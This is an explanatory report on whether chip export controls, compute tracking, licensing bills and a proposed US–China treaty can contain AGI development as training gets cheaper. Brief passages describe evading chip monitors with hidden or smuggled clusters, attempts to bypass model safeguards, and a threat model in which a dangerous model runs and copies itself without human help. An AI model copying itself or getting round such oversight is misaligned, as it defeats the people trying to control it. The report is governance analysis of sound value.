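# Whether compute controls and nonproliferation regimes can hold as AGI training costs fall

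## What the controls cover and why falling costs threaten them

Compute controls are rules about who may buy, own or use the specialised chips on which companies train advanced AI models. "Compute" means both the computing power that goes into a model and the chips that supply it. In October 2022, the United States barred sales to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI. Some researchers and officials want to go further and use control over chips to decide who can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work, or whether anyone may build it.

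The compute a developer needs for any given level of ability keeps falling. A rule that works today because very few companies can afford the chips can therefore stop working once many more can. There is disagreement about how soon that would happen and how much it would matter.

### Why chips are the usual point of control

Developers build AI models from data, algorithms and compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute is the easiest of these to govern and gives four reasons.

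Compute is detectable. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, usually in one large building with its own power and cooling. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, AI chips made by the American firm Nvidia, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Compute is also excludable, since whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and a chip busy with one job cannot do another. By contrast, anyone can copy published data and methods at almost no cost. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. Finally, compute is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up how fast each one runs, whereas nobody has a good way to count talent.

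The last reason is that the supply chain is concentrated. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips (GPUs, the usual kind of AI chip). One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactured most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett (2026) finds that a small number of plants still produce virtually all high-end AI chips.

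But only compute in bulk has these properties. A single gaming card in someone's flat is not easy to detect or take away, and Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving consumer hardware out of the controls. Monitoring large data centres has gaps too. A state could put one underground, and a satellite picture doesn't show what the owner is running inside.

### Training, inference and the size of a run

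Training creates a model, which is stored as a file of numbers called the model weights. For the largest openly available models, this file is about one terabyte. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Barnett estimates that training a leading model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running one copy takes only a few. Most of the world's AI compute nevertheless goes to inference, because companies run so many copies for so many users. Most proposals target training because it requires so many more chips than running a copy, and because anyone who obtains the weights once they exist can use them with modest equipment.

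Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. FLOP per second measures the speed of the hardware. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, compares the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP per second would then be the car's speed. FLOP counts are so large that people write them as powers of ten, and each increase of one in the exponent means ten times as much computation.

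A cluster is a group of chips linked closely enough to work on one task. Developers usually keep a cluster in one place because sending data over long distances slows the work.

An H100 can perform at most 990 trillion operations a second, and Sastry and colleagues assume that a training run gets 30% of that. At this rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 94 million chip-hours, or a little over six months on 20,000 H100s. At the rental price they use, $5.60 per chip-hour, it would cost roughly $520 million. Their own minimum is $100 million, which is what the same inputs yield for a run one-fifth the size, the size they estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4. At either price, only large companies could pay in early 2024.

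### Four kinds of control

An export control is a national rule that requires a licence to send listed goods to listed countries or buyers. The US introduced such controls on chips in October 2022 and revised them a year later. They cover data-centre chips and the machinery for making them, but largely exclude consumer hardware such as gaming chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them.

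Chip tracking means keeping a record of who holds each AI chip and where it is, possibly with inspections or features built into the chip to confirm the record. It matters to the other controls because a rule about who may have chips does little if nobody knows where the chips went. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that export controls assume someone can check on a chip after its sale and spot diversion through third countries, but provide no means of doing either.

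Under licensing, a developer needs government permission to train a model above a certain size. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a version in which only developers who submit to oversight may train potentially risky models, and access to the newest chips could depend on taking part. Sastry and colleagues report that critics expect licensing to shut out competitors and let large firms capture the regulator.

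Treaty limits on training are agreements between states to prohibit or restrict training runs above a set size, and to let one another check compliance. Under the treaty Barnett describes, states would ban runs over the limit, move all sizeable clusters into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research that makes the limit easier to get round, including research into more efficient training. There is little agreement on what the limit should be. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of eight proposals for international agreements, finds that four specify a limit, and that their thresholds for an outright ban range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The strictest proposal would also have governments license or monitor clusters above the equivalent of 16 H100s.

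Any of these four controls can form part of a nonproliferation regime, a set of rules that many states share to stop a dangerous technology from spreading to new holders. The nuclear regime is the usual model. National export controls fall short of such a regime, although Belfield, quoted by Ansari, sees in the American chip rules "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime".

### The two trends that cut costs

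Training gets cheaper because hardware improves, so a dollar buys more operations, and because algorithms improve, so a developer needs fewer operations to reach the same result. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* (Heim and Pilz) illustrates the combined effect with image recognition. Training a program to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

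Their figures for the two trends roughly account for that drop. The AI hardware performance that a dollar buys doubled about every two years, or fourfold over the four years. Better methods halved the compute needed for this task every nine months, which reduced it by a factor of about 40 over the same period. Together, these trends imply that the cost should have fallen about 160-fold, compared with an actual fall of 200-fold or slightly more. Most of the fall came from better algorithms, which, unlike hardware, can be copied freely.

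Image recognition is one narrow task, so its rate is not a sound basis for estimating the rate for AGI. For AI more broadly, Barnett cites estimates that the compute required falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year.

Sastry and colleagues observe that governing compute works best when an ability takes a lot of compute, when compute is expensive, and when using a lot of it requires a large data centre. Better algorithms weaken the first condition, and cheaper hardware weakens the second. The third would no longer hold if developers learned to split a training run efficiently across many small sites. Barnett describes a possible endpoint at which one consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, which would probably make control through compute infeasible.

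Heim and Pilz stress, however, that the companies with the most chips can use the same improvements. A small developer can now do what a large one did a few years ago, but the large one has meanwhile used the better methods and cheaper chips to train something stronger. Falling costs therefore need not erode the leaders' advantage, even as they make older capabilities widely available.

### Compute thresholds in law

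Legislators have already written training compute thresholds into law. The three best-known thresholds identify models whose developers have extra obligations to the public or the government, but none prohibits a training run.

The European Union's AI Act has the lowest threshold of the three. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. A developer can contest the classification by showing that the model's abilities do not warrant it (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these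 duties. It can evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. It had not done so by late July 2026, and the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under review. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that tens of models were about to cross the threshold.

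California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that this total includes the original run, later fine-tuning and other material modifications. The law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, protects whistleblowers, and allows the state's Attorney General to seek civil penalties. On 18 November 2026 the governor's office announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records that New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on the most advanced models.

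US Executive Order 14110, issued by President Biden in October 2023, also set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers had to tell the federal government about training runs above those thresholds and share their safety test results. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, through Executive Order 14148 according to Pistillo and colleagues. No federal threshold of this kind has replaced those in the order.

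Progress in AI creates pressure both to raise and to lower a fixed compute threshold. As budgets grow, more models cross the threshold, including ones that are no longer remarkable, and regulators come under pressure to raise it. Meanwhile, better algorithms let developers reach the same abilities with less compute, so anyone worried about a particular dangerous ability will want it lowered. California's legislators seem to have anticipated the second problem. The text of the law, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), includes a finding that smaller companies, or models behind the leading edge, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and call for further legislation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written before the law passed, advises against relying on training compute alone and would use it at most as a cheap first filter to identify developers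 who deserve a closer look.

### What it would mean for controls to hold

If a reporting rule's threshold is outdated, some developers escape paperwork. Failure is much more serious for controls meant to keep AGI in few hands or prevent it from being built, because somebody careless may then train an AGI that does not do what its makers intended and that they cannot stop. Some conclude that controls can only delay this, and that someone will eventually have to use an aligned AI, one that reliably pursues the intended goals, to prevent others from building an unsafe one.

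Whether controls can "hold" is really several questions, and people who seem to disagree are sometimes answering different ones.

One question is whether controls can hold against a rival state. A large state can spend billions, smuggle chips, hide data centres and try to build its own chip industry, so denying it all advanced compute would be difficult. A more modest aim is to keep it behind. Success then depends on the gap between the two sides, and cheaper training helps both, so falling costs alone do not determine whether the controls work.

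A small group, such as a criminal gang or a reckless start-up, doesn't need the world's best model if a weaker one is dangerous enough. The relevant cost is therefore that of reaching a fixed level of ability, which falls every year. A control could work well against a rival government but fail against a few people with rented chips, or the reverse.

How long the controls must hold depends on their purpose. A few years might be enough to prepare defences against a particular misuse, while a treaty meant to prevent AGI would have to last as long as the danger does. Enforcement also takes time to set up. Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into chips to count their operations need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to spread widely enough. If better algorithms undid a training limit within five years, the meters would arrive too late to enforce it.

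## The case that chip controls can keep AGI in few hands

The most ambitious claims for chip controls concern small groups more than rival governments. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out a plan for states that expect superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at nearly all cognitive work. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. Under the plan, states deter one another from racing for dominance and compete by making chips and adopting AI at home. They also keep dangerous AI away from everyone else, which the paper calls nonproliferation.

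### Whom the plan would exclude

Hendrycks and colleagues want to exclude terrorists and other "rogue actors", who might use AI to engineer a pathogen or attack critical infrastructure. They treat superpowers separately, because one superpower can deter another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. Such a threat works on a government that has data centres to lose and behaves fairly predictably. It may not deter a terrorist cell, so Hendrycks and colleagues want to limit what the cell can do.

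China would therefore still be among the "few hands." The paper advises superpowers against trying to be the only state with capable AI, and calls it implausible that a company could keep its secrets from another superpower's spies.

Keeping AGI in few hands is much easier if the controls don't have to stop the superpowers. A terrorist group can't build a chip industry or hide a data centre underground. As long as a dangerous model takes thousands of chips to train, the group would have to obtain a very conspicuous shipment and then find megawatts of power to run the chips.

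Rivals also have a reason to cooperate on chip controls. The United States worked with the Soviet Union and China on nuclear, chemical and biological arms for the sake of its own safety. After the Soviet collapse, it ran the Nunn–Lugar programme, which helped secure enriched uranium and chemical weapons left poorly guarded in Russia. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the same logic to apply to chips. The United States would want China to keep track of its chips, just as it wants Russia to keep track of its uranium. If the United States guarded its own chips this closely, that might encourage China to do the same.

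The US controls already in force are aimed at China, which complicates the plan. In the plan's example of smuggling, a facility in Singapore buys chips under a valid licence and reroutes them to China. An inventory that keeps chips from terrorists would also help the US keep them from China, and Chinese officials would presumably notice. But the plan doesn't strictly require China to join an American system. China would only need to guard its own chips, which it has reason to do whatever it thinks of export controls.

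### Knowing where every chip is

The first layer of the plan, which the authors call compute security, aims to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". They argue that compute largely determines what a model can do, citing analyses that found a correlation of over 95% between the compute behind a model and its score on standard tests. According to the authors, this relationship has held across fifteen orders of magnitude of compute. On this view, a group without chips can't make up for the lack by being clever.

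The record of each chip would begin at its sale. Anyone selling high-end chips would apply for a licence that identified the chips, the recipient and any intended transfers. Firms with a good compliance record might skip this step if they reported every resale or relocation to the authorities. BIS, the US export control office, already runs a licensing system, so the authors think governments could start quickly and without delaying ordinary trade.

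To verify the record of where chips are, Hendrycks and colleagues want more enforcement officers to visit data centres and compare the chips there with the declared inventory. Between visits, tamper-evident cameras like those nuclear inspectors use would show whether the chips had moved. They say satellite images can easily reveal undeclared data centres. Sastry and colleagues were less confident about detecting a state that builds underground, but it is a fair assumption about a group with less money. Anyone caught with unauthorised chips could face fines, criminal charges or a ban on future shipments.

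Under the plan, inspectors would also verify the disposal of any chip its owner declared broken or obsolete, much as they do with chemical or nuclear material, so that nobody could secretly resell it. This matters more as training gets cheaper, because a chip that is too slow for this year's leading model may be good enough to reproduce the leading model of a few years ago.

Chips have one advantage over uranium, which is that engineers can design them to enforce rules. Much of this is possible through changes to firmware, the code closest to the hardware, without a new chip design. Nvidia's H100 already has security features for corporate customers, including sealed areas in which a program can run without outside interference. Hendrycks and colleagues would adapt these to national security in several ways:

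- A chip could work out its location from the time that signals take to reach it from several known landmarks, and shut down or limit itself in an unauthorised country. The method is accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is enough to identify most countries, though for Singapore an error of that size takes in its neighbours.
- A chip could need a fresh cryptographic signature from its provider at regular intervals to keep working, so that a stolen chip would eventually stop, rather like an iPhone that its owner has reported lost.
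- A chip could refuse to connect to any chip outside an approved list, which would make it hard to assemble a large cluster in secret. It could also require permission to switch from inference to training.

Manufacturers could add seals and motion sensors that disable a chip when someone tampers with it or moves it unexpectedly. The proposal aims to supplement export controls by reducing the number of smuggled chips that work, not to provide perfect security. It expects protection to improve as owners replace old chips with new ones.

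### Guarding the weights and the finished systems

Chip records do little to control a model that already exists, because running it takes so few chips. A terrorist group would do better to steal a model, or wait for someone to publish one, than to train its own. The second layer of the plan, information security, is meant to prevent this by protecting the model weights and the research ideas behind them.

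The authors aim to keep these weights from well-resourced terrorists and from insiders who might leak them for ideological reasons. They argue that securing the weights against a superpower would take years of extreme effort and drive away people the companies need. At most US AI companies, more than a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals, and many of their colleagues would also struggle to get a security clearance. The authors consider theft by a rival superpower less dangerous than publication because, if a model can help make a bioweapon, a superpower that steals its weights is much less likely to make the weapon than somebody who downloads them.

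Most of the measures they propose are ordinary. Companies would require a second proof of identity at login, give staff access to the weights only if they need it, and close the blinds during internal presentations. Governments would help firms vet recruits and would share intelligence about hackers. More unusually, they suggest that companies announce, truthfully or not, that their weights contain hidden backdoors, so that thieves will be afraid to use them. States would also agree that nobody may release the weights of a model as capable as an expert virologist, since no one can take weights back once they are public.

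The third layer, called AI security, applies to models that a company keeps on its own servers and lets customers use. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests, screen their inputs and outputs, and add mechanisms that interrupt a model when its internal processing involves weapons. Some systems reportedly withstood tens of thousands of attempts to bypass such safeguards before one succeeded. Customers with a legitimate need, such as virologists, could get fuller access after proving their identity, and a company could cut off anyone who misused it.

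The authors think no layer has to be perfect, because each one catches some of what the others miss. That is reasonable for a terrorist who must get past all of them. It is less reassuring when a single failure bypasses the other layers. For example, once a model's weights are published, people can run them on unregistered chips and remove the safeguards.

### How far the uranium comparison goes

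Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips with fissile material, such as enriched uranium, and with the chemicals used to make chemical weapons. Making advanced chips, like enriching uranium, requires a complex industrial process and a lot of money. More compute allows a more capable model, much as more fissile material allows a larger explosion. In each case, a government can monitor the physical ingredient more easily than the knowledge of how to use it.

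Governments also have experience with this kind of control. The Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinates exports of nuclear material, and officials track shipments and measure quantities before and after transit. The Australia Group, an informal group of countries, harmonises export rules to prevent the spread of chemical and biological weapons. Export controls have been credited with helping to make catastrophes with such weapons rare. They probably did help, although it is unclear from the record how much was due to them and how much to the difficulty of building the weapons.

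The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on quantity. A bomb needs enough uranium to sustain a chain reaction. A skilled designer needs somewhat less than a clumsy one, but physics sets a minimum, so inspectors can work out how much missing material to worry about. No such minimum is known for AI, and as training gets cheaper, inspectors should worry about smaller numbers of missing chips.

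The training run from the previous section illustrates the problem. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 94 million chip-hours on H100s, so a group with 1,000 smuggled H100s would need almost eleven years to complete it. Now suppose that the compute required falls threefold each year, which is the low end of the range Barnett cites. After five years, the same result takes 243 times less compute, and the same 1,000 chips could produce it in 16 days. The smugglers haven't improved at all in the meantime. (The example assumes that they know the better methods and can use them, and nobody has established that a model of this size would be dangerous enough.)

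Firmware that only reduces the number of working smuggled chips therefore protects well while a dangerous model takes tens of thousands of them, but poorly once it takes a few hundred. The 95% correlation shows that models trained with more compute tend to score higher, but developers could still reach the same score next year with a third of the compute.

Hendrycks and colleagues mention a time when AI development "requires fewer computational resources", but place it in "the far future". They suggest that AI inspectors could help then by examining a developer's code on site and reporting only whether it complied with the rules. On-site inspectors, whether human or AI, would still need to know which sites to visit.

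Their proposal to protect research ideas as well as weights is a better answer. Better algorithms make training cheaper for outsiders only if outsiders learn of them. If the leading companies kept their most efficient methods secret, the compute a terrorist group needed would fall more slowly than the compute the companies needed. It is hard to say how much more slowly, because researchers change jobs and talk to one another, others may find the same methods independently, and the authors don't expect to keep secrets from a superpower.

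### Whether a lead in compute is enough

Defenders of chip controls can also cite Heim and Pilz's point that cheaper training benefits the companies with the most chips too. This is a good answer to the worry that a laggard will overtake the leaders, and it suggests that falling costs alone won't put the most capable systems into many hands. But it doesn't settle the matter, because an AGI can also endanger people whose own systems are just as capable or more so.

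It does much less for the plan in *Superintelligence Strategy*, whose chip controls are aimed mainly at terrorists. A model with an expert virologist's skill is just as useful for making a pathogen even if Google has a better one. Those with the most compute will usually encounter a dangerous ability first and have some time to prepare before it spreads, but whether they can use that time depends on the threat.

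The standoff between superpowers isn't meant to last for decades. But terrorists will still be around when it ends, and by then they will need fewer chips to train AGI.

### Licensing proposals in the US Congress

Hendrycks and colleagues would license the sale of chips but are wary of licensing the companies that train models. They argue that the best safeguards can change from year to year and that most government agencies lack the expertise to keep up. They would have the government test safeguards, partly because much of what is known about weapons of mass destruction is classified. Otherwise, they lean towards legal liability. If somebody used a model to cause grave harm, the law would presume its developer partly responsible, which would give developers a reason to keep improving their safeguards.

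Some members of Congress would go further. In early December 2026 there were three main proposals for regulating the most advanced models, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None would override stronger state laws.

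The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). That version would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. Trahan's revision drops the override, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. Under the revised bill, the government could block a dangerous model, but developers would face no binding federal safety standards. Independent organisations would do the checking.

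Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would create a full licensing system. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so the government could stop a release simply by withholding approval. Here too, independent organisations would verify the models. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

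Of the three proposals, the SAFE AI Act would involve the government most deeply in AI companies' work. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline on 19 November and have since released a discussion draft. It is the only one of the three with support from both parties, as Maloy is a Republican. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test each model before the company used it, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also lists civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

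The SAFE AI draft also comes closest to a control on compute. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to frontier models. Compute is the most obvious input, so the wording could probably support a cap on training runs. Hashim and colleagues add that the center could in effect ban fully automated AI research. They regard timing as the draft's biggest problem, because the emergency power would take effect almost at once but most of the other measures would take 18 months.

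Any of the three could close a gap left by chip records. If publishing weights counts as release, a government that can block releases can stop an American company from publishing a model that would help make a pathogen. But by the time a company seeks approval for release, the weights exist and may already have been stolen. Testing before internal use, as in the SAFE AI draft, happens earlier, though still after training. A licence also restrains only those who apply for one or whom the government can find. The government could find a group that trained a model in secret only through its chips, so licensing still depends on chip records, and the fewer chips a dangerous model needs, the less those records will reveal.

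The current Congress ends in early January 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then lapses, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

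## The case for limits that bind every country

An American licensing law would not stop anyone from training a model in another country. If the United States stopped training advanced models altogether, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. If China stopped too, but nobody enforced the halt in other countries, they expect the next developer to catch up within a couple of years. They conclude that a limit has to apply everywhere.

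Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote the draft agreement, which MIRI published in November 2025. Hendrycks and colleagues would leave the superpowers to deter one another. The MIRI draft would stop the superpowers as well, before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research and so hasten superintelligence. The MIRI staff who wrote it think nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. If they are right, one built by a careful government would be about as dangerous as one built by a reckless company, so keeping the chips in responsible hands would not help.

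They also think a limit on training would fail if research continued as usual, because better methods would let people do more with the compute they were still allowed. The draft therefore restricts some research as well as the use of chips.

### The training limits

States that joined would ban every training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval, and smaller runs would not. A stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of existing models. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and developers had published the weights of many of them. Governments cannot get those copies back, but they can forbid large training runs to improve them.

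To get approval, a developer would hand over its training code, give supervised access to its data and estimate the compute it needed. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing. They would also check that the developer used only methods on an approved list, so that a new, more efficient method would show up as a violation.

The limits are low. In a post explaining the thresholds, MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two 2025 models that were near but not at the leading edge, took four and five times as much compute, respectively. The draft would therefore put new models well behind existing ones. Scher and colleagues point out that arms treaties have forced similar rollbacks, as when the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large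 warships.

MIRI would prefer to limit what a model can do, but developers learn what it can do only after training it, which may be too late. No one knows how much compute a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher would take. Developers can use formulas called scaling laws to predict, from the amount of training compute, how well a model will guess the next piece of a text. But it is hard to tell from that score which dangerous abilities the model will have, and the formulas assume that methods and data stay the same.

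MIRI calls its own threshold of 10^24 FLOP "a gamble". It argues that a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff somewhere ahead should brake. It also expected negotiations to take one or two years, during which training would become more efficient. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a 10^24 FLOP run after those negotiations would match a 2025 run of 3 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B were both trained with compute in that range, so most of the safety margin could be gone before the agreement took effect.

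One reader of MIRI's post warned that the proposal would look extreme beside existing law. The European threshold is ten times higher than the proposed limit and California's is a hundred times higher, and neither prohibits anything. The reader also suspected that legislators had chosen their numbers for political reasons, and MIRI replied that it had concentrated on safety. The comparison shows how hard the limit would be to pass, but it is weak evidence on whether the limit is too low, because a ban has to stop developers before they reach the danger, not just identify the ones worth watching as a reporting threshold does.

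Another reader made the opposite criticism, that superintelligence might be possible with only 10^20 FLOP, or about 27 hours on a single H100. This reader thought that no government could enforce a limit that low and that no plan should depend on one. The possibility is hard to dismiss because MIRI admits that nobody knows the safe level.

### Registering and gathering the chips

To enforce the training limits, states would have to know where the chips are. The draft covers any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, each state would find all such clusters on its territory, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of them, with locations and serial numbers. States would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had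 seen them destroyed.

Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger centre and use them remotely, much as cloud customers already do. Companies could keep running existing models, provided inspectors could confirm that the chips were not training new ones.

The figure of 16 follows from the training limits. Running at half their top speed in low-precision arithmetic, 16 unregistered H100s could pass the approval threshold of 10^22 operations in about a week, but would take two years to reach the ban at 10^24. Few individuals own that many chips, so the registration rule would hardly affect hobbyists.

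Finding every cluster above this size would probably be difficult. Scher and colleagues think that 100,000 chips in one place are easy to find and 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. MIRI admits that a limit of 16 "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

Failing to detect a few dozen chips would do little harm at first. But on the same assumptions, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could complete a prohibited run of 10^24 FLOP in less than 12 days, though a run of 10^26 FLOP would take it more than three years. The agreement is much better at preventing very large runs than at enforcing its own limit, so its safety depends on how much a developer can do with between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP.

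### Restrictions on research

If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, governments have to monitor clusters a third the size each year to get the same protection. If they started with clusters of 16 H100s, they would have to monitor individual chips in less than three years and eventually ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

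Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of normal progress. Another such jump would give the inspectors little warning. An entirely different approach to AI might need so little compute that the chip rules would be irrelevant. People learn from far less data than current models do, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist.

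The draft therefore restricts research into methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research into training a model across scattered, unmonitored sites, and into better AI chips or ways of making them. An international technical body would decide which work to ban and which to allow under supervision. Researchers could still work on specific applications such as drug discovery, medical diagnosis and self-driving cars.

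Each state would appoint an agency to stay in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted work, track their employment and place auditors in some organisations. By one estimate, the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced models. Groups that small can be watched, but around 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences and millions know the basics.

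The United States has restricted science before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen discovered it. The country also treated encryption as a munition until 1996. The encryption precedent is not encouraging, because the earlier attempt to restrict RSA failed.

The obvious objection to limits on research is that people can develop new ideas without buying anything an inspector could count. Scher and colleagues partly accept this. They expect intelligence agencies to notice a secret programme with many researchers and chips, but a project on an alternative approach to AI might involve only a few people with ordinary computers. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett, who also co-wrote the MIRI draft, adds that governments may refuse to let inspectors into classified laboratories. Once AI systems can do the research themselves,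 monitoring human researchers will achieve much less. Barnett still thinks restraint would need some limits on research to last more than a few months.

A ban on research can be useful even if some people evade it, because researchers build on one another's results. Scher and colleagues suggest restricting publication and funding first, assuming that most researchers want to keep their jobs and obey the law. This would probably slow progress a good deal, but it would not stop a determined government.

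Some people will object that tracking researchers and gathering chips under state supervision would help authoritarian governments. The authors concede the risk and suggest limiting the new authorities' powers. They mainly reply that the present course is worse, because one to ten people could end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. That reply will persuade only those who already think superintelligence is likely and fairly close.

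### The US–China council and states that refuse

An executive council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. It would act by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of that body could change the training limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it.

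A small council can decide quickly when its members agree. However, the training limits would have to come down as methods improved, and either of the two governments could block a reduction. Inspecting a suspected secret site would also need consensus, so each government could apparently block an inspection on its own territory. Both would still have their own spies and satellites, and the technical body would have to share all its information with both governments. Blocking an inspection would also arouse suspicion.

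Other states would have a reason to join, because members could own AI chips under supervision, while sales to non-members would normally be forbidden. Taiwan, where most AI chips are made, could accept inspections without formally joining. It already has a similar arrangement for its nuclear facilities.

If a state refused to join and tried to build superintelligence, members would begin with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, any member could sabotage the project through a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The attacker would have to publicly explain its reasons and stop once the threat had gone, and other members would promise not to retaliate. The paper cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. A member could leave with 12 months'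 notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large clusters first, and could be attacked if it resumed work on superintelligence.

Such threats could work against a small country, but carrying one out against the United States or China would mean one nuclear power attacking another. The agreement therefore depends on both governments believing that a superintelligence built anywhere would endanger them. Scher and colleagues say that neither government was concerned enough in mid-2025. MIRI's *Summary* suggests that a crisis or near miss might change this. It also describes a gradual route in which the two countries first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate binding limits.

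The agreement has no end date. The authors would consider lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers had been solving problems for years and broadly agreed on which methods work. The authors think this could take decades.

### How governments could lose the option

MIRI's gradual route assumes that governments will still be able to impose limits when they decide to. Barnett examines this assumption and finds 15 developments that could make restraint much harder or impossible.

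Three of them concern hardware. Chips could spread until governments can no longer find enough of them, new manufacturers could appear outside the present supply chain, or owners could learn to deceive the monitors. Four would make the training limit ineffective: better algorithms, training across scattered sites, new approaches to AI, and a failure to enforce the research restrictions. Another three concern dangerous models, which a developer might train, release, or let run and copy themselves without human help. The remaining five are political. Societies could come to depend on AI, companies could lobby against limits, and states could refuse inspections or be unwilling to enforce the limits. A war between the United States and China would also make an agreement very unlikely.

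Barnett thinks governments could recover fairly easily from lobbying, refusal of inspections, reluctance to enforce and deception of chip monitors, but would have difficulty retrieving chips that had already spread or undoing progress in distributed training. Barnett regards five developments as almost impossible to reverse: better algorithms, new approaches to AI, and the training, release or independent spread of a dangerous model.

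These are one researcher's judgements, but the pattern is plausible, since publishing an algorithm is irreversible in a way that people's views on a treaty are not. Counting on a crisis to persuade governments is therefore risky, because the means of control may be gone by then.

Governments might miss the last moment to act and find out only afterwards, because no warning sign marks it. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or can predict before training what a model will be able to do. There is also no reliable test for whether an AI could drive the development of a dangerous successor on its own.

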